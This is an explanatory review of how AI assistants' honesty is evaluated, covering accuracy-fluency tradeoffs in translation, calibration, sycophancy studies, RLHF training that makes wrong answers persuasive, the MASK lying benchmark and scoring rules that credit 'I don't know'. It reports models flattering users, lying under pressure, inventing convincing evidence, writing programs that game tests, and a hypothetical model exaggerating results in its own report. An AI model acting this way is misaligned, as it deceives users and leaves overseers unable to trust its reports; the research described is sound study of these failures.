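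A weakness of this reply is that whoever writes the purposes decides whose needs count. A developer who imagines only employees with simple finances will learn only how helpful the assistant is to those employees. Real conversations are a better source of purposes, but users often don't explain what they want, and asking them afterwards takes effort. Some purposes also can't be made very precise. Someone who wants to talk about a bad day may only want to feel better, and then their own judgment is the main evidence of whether the assistant helped.

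Only the rater and the person playing the user should know the user's purpose. If the assistant is told, the test no longer measures whether it can find out what the user needs, which is where many of the medical conversations failed. For the tax question, the person playing the user would get an employee's payslip and type the original request, and the rater would check which number that person wrote on the form.

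## Judging honesty

An employee who reads "You can deduct $750" can't tell from the sentence that the correct figure is zero. Readers of translations have the same problem. A patient who can't read German has no reason to doubt the mistranslation "The doctor advised her to make the trip", but she would probably be suspicious of "Doctor has advised to her against trip", which keeps the original meaning. Readers could once treat clumsy wording as a sign that a translation might be wrong, but current systems rarely produce it.

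### When fluent text hides lost meaning

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, call a translation system perfectly natural if nobody can reliably tell its output from text that people wrote in the target language. They describe a program that would meet this standard by ignoring the source and printing random passages by native writers. Its translations would be useless, but a judge who saw only the translations could not tell.

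The paper argues that a translation system can almost never be both as accurate and as natural as possible. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means that the speaker's teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that she is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. The paper defines A(N) as the highest accuracy any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Raising N can only rule out systems, so A(N) either stays level or falls.

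Whether accuracy and naturalness trade off depends on what counts as natural. The tradeoff would disappear if evaluators took the most accurate translations as their model of natural English. Flamich and colleagues insist that the standard for natural English must not depend on the source language, which seems right, since a reader of English doesn't care which language a text came from. The proof doesn't show how large the tradeoff is, but they expect it to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

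Their evidence from real systems is weaker than the theory. In the human ratings from WMT24, accuracy and fluency rise together among the weaker systems. Among the strongest, the more accurate systems tend to be less fluent, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. But systems of similar overall quality would show this pattern anyway, because one that is more accurate must be less fluent to reach the same total. The researchers also simulated the tradeoff by generating 1,024 translations of each sentence and picking the best ones for different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. That method will always show a tradeoff unless the same translation scores highest on both.

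A single score hides the tradeoff between accuracy and fluency, however large the tradeoff is. Suppose one system gets 90 for accuracy and 70 for fluency, and another gets 70 for accuracy and 90 for fluency. Both average 80, but a hospital should choose the more accurate system, and a publisher of novels might prefer the more fluent one. Flamich and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the two qualities separately, as Popov and colleagues did in their RATE protocol.

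A vote between two assistants' answers combines even more qualities. Splitting the vote into several scores helps only if one of them measures truth, and the criteria for open-ended answers in the multilingual task run by Kocmi and colleagues did not include it. The tradeoff between fluency and accuracy may not apply to assistants. A translator working into English has to choose between an odd sentence and a lost detail, but an assistant can say it is unsure and still write well.

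### Four qualities that can come apart

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the ferry to an island runs on Sundays. **Truthfulness** is whether the answer is true. **Honesty**, by the working definition given at the start, is whether the answer gives a true picture of what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is. If the model learned an old timetable, it may answer yes no matter who asks or how. Such a sincere mistake makes the answer false but not dishonest.

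Suppose the model answers that there is no Sunday ferry whenever someone asks neutrally, but tells a user who has already booked a hotel that there is one. By coincidence, the ferry company has just restored the service. The answer to the user with the booking is true but dishonest, because the model gives the opposite answer to everyone who asks neutrally.

**Non-deception** means that an answer doesn't create a false impression that the model had the information to prevent. For example, a user planning a day trip asks about Sunday ferries, and the assistant, which has the timetable, replies that a boat leaves at nine. This is true, but no boat returns until Monday, so the user wrongly believes the day trip is possible and will have to spend the night on the island.

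**Calibration** is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with weather forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model that says it is 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time is badly calibrated, though it may be reporting its confidence sincerely. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

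### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the task.

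| Instruction to the model | Texts with errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three kinds of text in exactly the wrong order. The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 texts each, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis. But the workers reported half as many errors in the assertive texts as in the ordinary ones, and nothing suggests that the assertive texts really had fewer. The cautious texts may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

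Other workers rated the overall quality of the texts, and their ratings correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive the texts sounded. A confident tone may raise ratings, or better texts may sound more confident. Of the faults examined in an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance.

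However, tone and quality can be separated. At the same rated quality, Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B. Hosking and colleagues suspect that Llama's more intensive preference training explains the difference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants for **sycophancy**, the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

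Some deference to a user who objects is reasonable, so these results don't prove dishonesty. A test with poems comes closer to proving it. The researchers chose 15 famous poems whose authors every assistant could name when asked directly. They then asked the assistants to analyze each poem, but attributed it to the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without comment.

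To find out whether human preferences caused this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest influences, though no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

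Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) complicate this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three preference datasets supported the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved support. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column covers claims about moral or personal matters that the model graded as wrong.

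| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement even on these wrong claims, while the annotators of Community Alignment, from five countries, slightly preferred disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta conclude that the results weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter. This describes the data fairly, but a small average preference isn't reassuring by itself, because training can amplify it if it is consistent, as the work on reward-model overoptimisation suggests. The researchers also warn that a model trained on data full of users who are right could learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

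They found other sources of sycophancy. When they trained a small model with judges whose rubrics stressed values like supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than with rubrics that played these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can also spread through the model chosen to generate the preference data.

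Sycophancy can get past a developer's own user tests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) reports that users in trials had seemed to like the update, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

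Counting how often a model changes its answer isn't enough to measure sycophancy, because some changes are corrections. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive and a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive. A model that never changed its answer would make no regressive changes, but it would also repeat its mistakes after users corrected them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately and testing the same question with users who hold opposite views. If a model tells one user that the ferry runs and another that it doesn't, depending on what each hopes, an evaluator can tell that at least one answer is wrong without checking the timetable.

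### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes errors harder to notice. In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models in three ways and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs.

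| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of all outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share that were correct barely changed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote.

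The 35 people who judged the questions were careful, experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgment. They had the passage on their screens, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, and they had three minutes. Having the source did not help them much without time to read it, and the same was true of the WMT raters who spent 34 seconds on a segment.

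When the researchers rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards were probably the cause. The models were small even for 2024, and the preference training did not make them better at either task. A current model that gives fewer wrong answers might mislead people less often overall, even if its remaining errors were more persuasive.

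The raters' mistakes show only that the models' arguments were convincing. Despite its title, the study doesn't show that the models were dishonest, because a model that argues well for a wrong answer may internally represent that answer as true.

### What a single answer can't show

A translation rater can check meaning because the source text is on the screen. A fact-checker can check an assistant's claims if someone supplies the evidence, as claim-level methods do with Wikipedia. Honesty also depends on what the model represents as true. Two models could give identical answers about the ferry, one sincerely and the other only to please the user, and even an expert couldn't tell from the answer alone which model was sincere.

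| Quality | What a rater needs besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a translation | The source text |
| Truthfulness | Evidence about the subject |
| Non-deception | The user's purpose and the information the model had |
| Calibration | Many other answers, with the model's confidence and whether each was right |
| Honesty | Other evidence of what the model represents as true |

Developers can judge answers by their truth alone where someone can supply the evidence, but people often ask an assistant because they don't have it. An assistant that is honest about its doubts also helps them decide which answers to check.

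Another reply is that researchers can look inside the model, and Wen and colleagues tried a method that does this. It separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own preference-trained model. If that model internally represented its wrong answers as true, there may have been no dishonesty to find. Better methods may do more, but their evidence would still come from outside the answer.

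### Comparing answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets this additional evidence by asking the model more than once. Each of its 1,500 test cases concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

1. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
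2. They give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false. For this fact, it could be a request for a press release from an official who wants poverty to look rare.
3. A language model works out what each answer says about the fact, and a program compares the results.

The test counts a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the facts. The sincere mistake about the ferry would therefore count as honest, and the answer that was true by luck would not. Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean only that a model gives and uses the same answer consistently, and they don't claim that models have beliefs as people do.

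Among the ten models for which the paper lists exact figures, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score). All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the opposite correlations show that the test measures something other than knowledge.

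The test supports the central argument because it needs several answers to identify a lie. Whether everything it counts as a lie is one is more debatable. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six kinds of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A user who asks for a false text isn't deceived by getting one, although its later readers may be. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of a small model, Llama 2 7B, by 12.2 points. So the test partly measures how readily a model goes along with a bad request, which matters but differs from lying to the person who asked.

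The test misses other kinds of dishonesty. It doesn't cover omissions, so the assistant that failed to mention the return ferry would pass. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies either, so a model that always dodged the question would get a perfect honesty score. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would look sincere even if it wasn't. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly notes that methods that detect made-up facts by looking for disagreement between a model's answers can miss consistent errors.

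The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the test's result 83.6% of the time. This gives the test some support, though the replies come from the model whose honesty is in question.

### Reports about a model's own work

Models increasingly carry out long tasks and then report what they did, which gives evaluators another way to check them. Suppose a developer asks a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The model's best attempt achieves 15% of the human method's gain, but its write-up describes the result as close to the human method's. A reader needs the experimental record (the code, measurements and failed runs) to detect the exaggeration.

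A rater could check such a report against the record, as one checks a translation against its source text. The rater could mark every claim that the record contradicts and every failed experiment that the report leaves out, much as an MQM rater marks mistranslations and omissions. A rater can also use the logs to determine whether an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor, whatever the agent says. Claims about a model's own actions may therefore be easier to check than most of its claims about the world, if the record is complete and the model can't edit it.

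Even so, the record mainly shows whether a report is true. A model, like a human researcher, may overstate a result because it misread a noisy measurement. The case for dishonesty is stronger if the model's notes contain the correct figure and its report gives a more favorable one. Raters may have to read thousands of lines to find the correct figure, and they will miss it if they have only three minutes.

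### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Developers can also reward honesty about uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so it scored the same as a wrong answer. On such a test, a model loses nothing by guessing someone's birthday, and it will be right about once in 365 tries. Hosking's raters created a similar incentive by penalising refusals more than factual errors.

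Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

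Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both have good reason to answer the same 60 questions, and each gets 57 of them right. On the other 40, the cautious model says "I don't know", while the guessing model answers them all and gets 10 right.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 57 | 67 |
| 50% | 1 | 54 | 34 |
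| 75% | 3 | 48 | −32 |
| 90% | 9 | 30 | −230 |

Ordinary grading puts the guessing model 10 points ahead, and every other row puts it behind. A model that never answered would score 0 in every row, so the rule doesn't reward declining every question. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so it should be higher for a question about the dose of a medicine than for a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, because a model can't apply it without being given it.

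"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple and convincing proof that guessing raises a model's score under ordinary grading. It doesn't test whether changing the benchmarks would lead developers to build models that make things up less often. A chart it reprints from OpenAI gives some reason for hope. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The early model had useful information about its own uncertainty, so better incentives might preserve it.

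The rule rewards good decisions about when to answer, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. A sincere but overconfident model loses points, and a model that says "I don't know" when it knows the answer gives up only the point it would have earned. Uncertainty also isn't always a choice between answering and staying silent, since an assistant may be sure that a lack of nitrogen can turn tomato leaves yellow but unsure whether that is the cause in a user's garden.

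For such answers, evaluators could ask the model for a probability for each claim and grade it with the Brier score, a standard rule for scoring weather forecasts. The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its real confidence. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and about 0.36 if it states 95%.

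Both rules need questions whose answers someone has established independently, such as questions about tomato plants whose problems a laboratory has diagnosed. When a description is too incomplete for a diagnosis, an evaluator using the 75% threshold could deduct 3 points from an answer that confidently gives a fertiliser plan and none from an answer that asks which leaves turned yellow first. The score would not depend on whether raters liked the plan.
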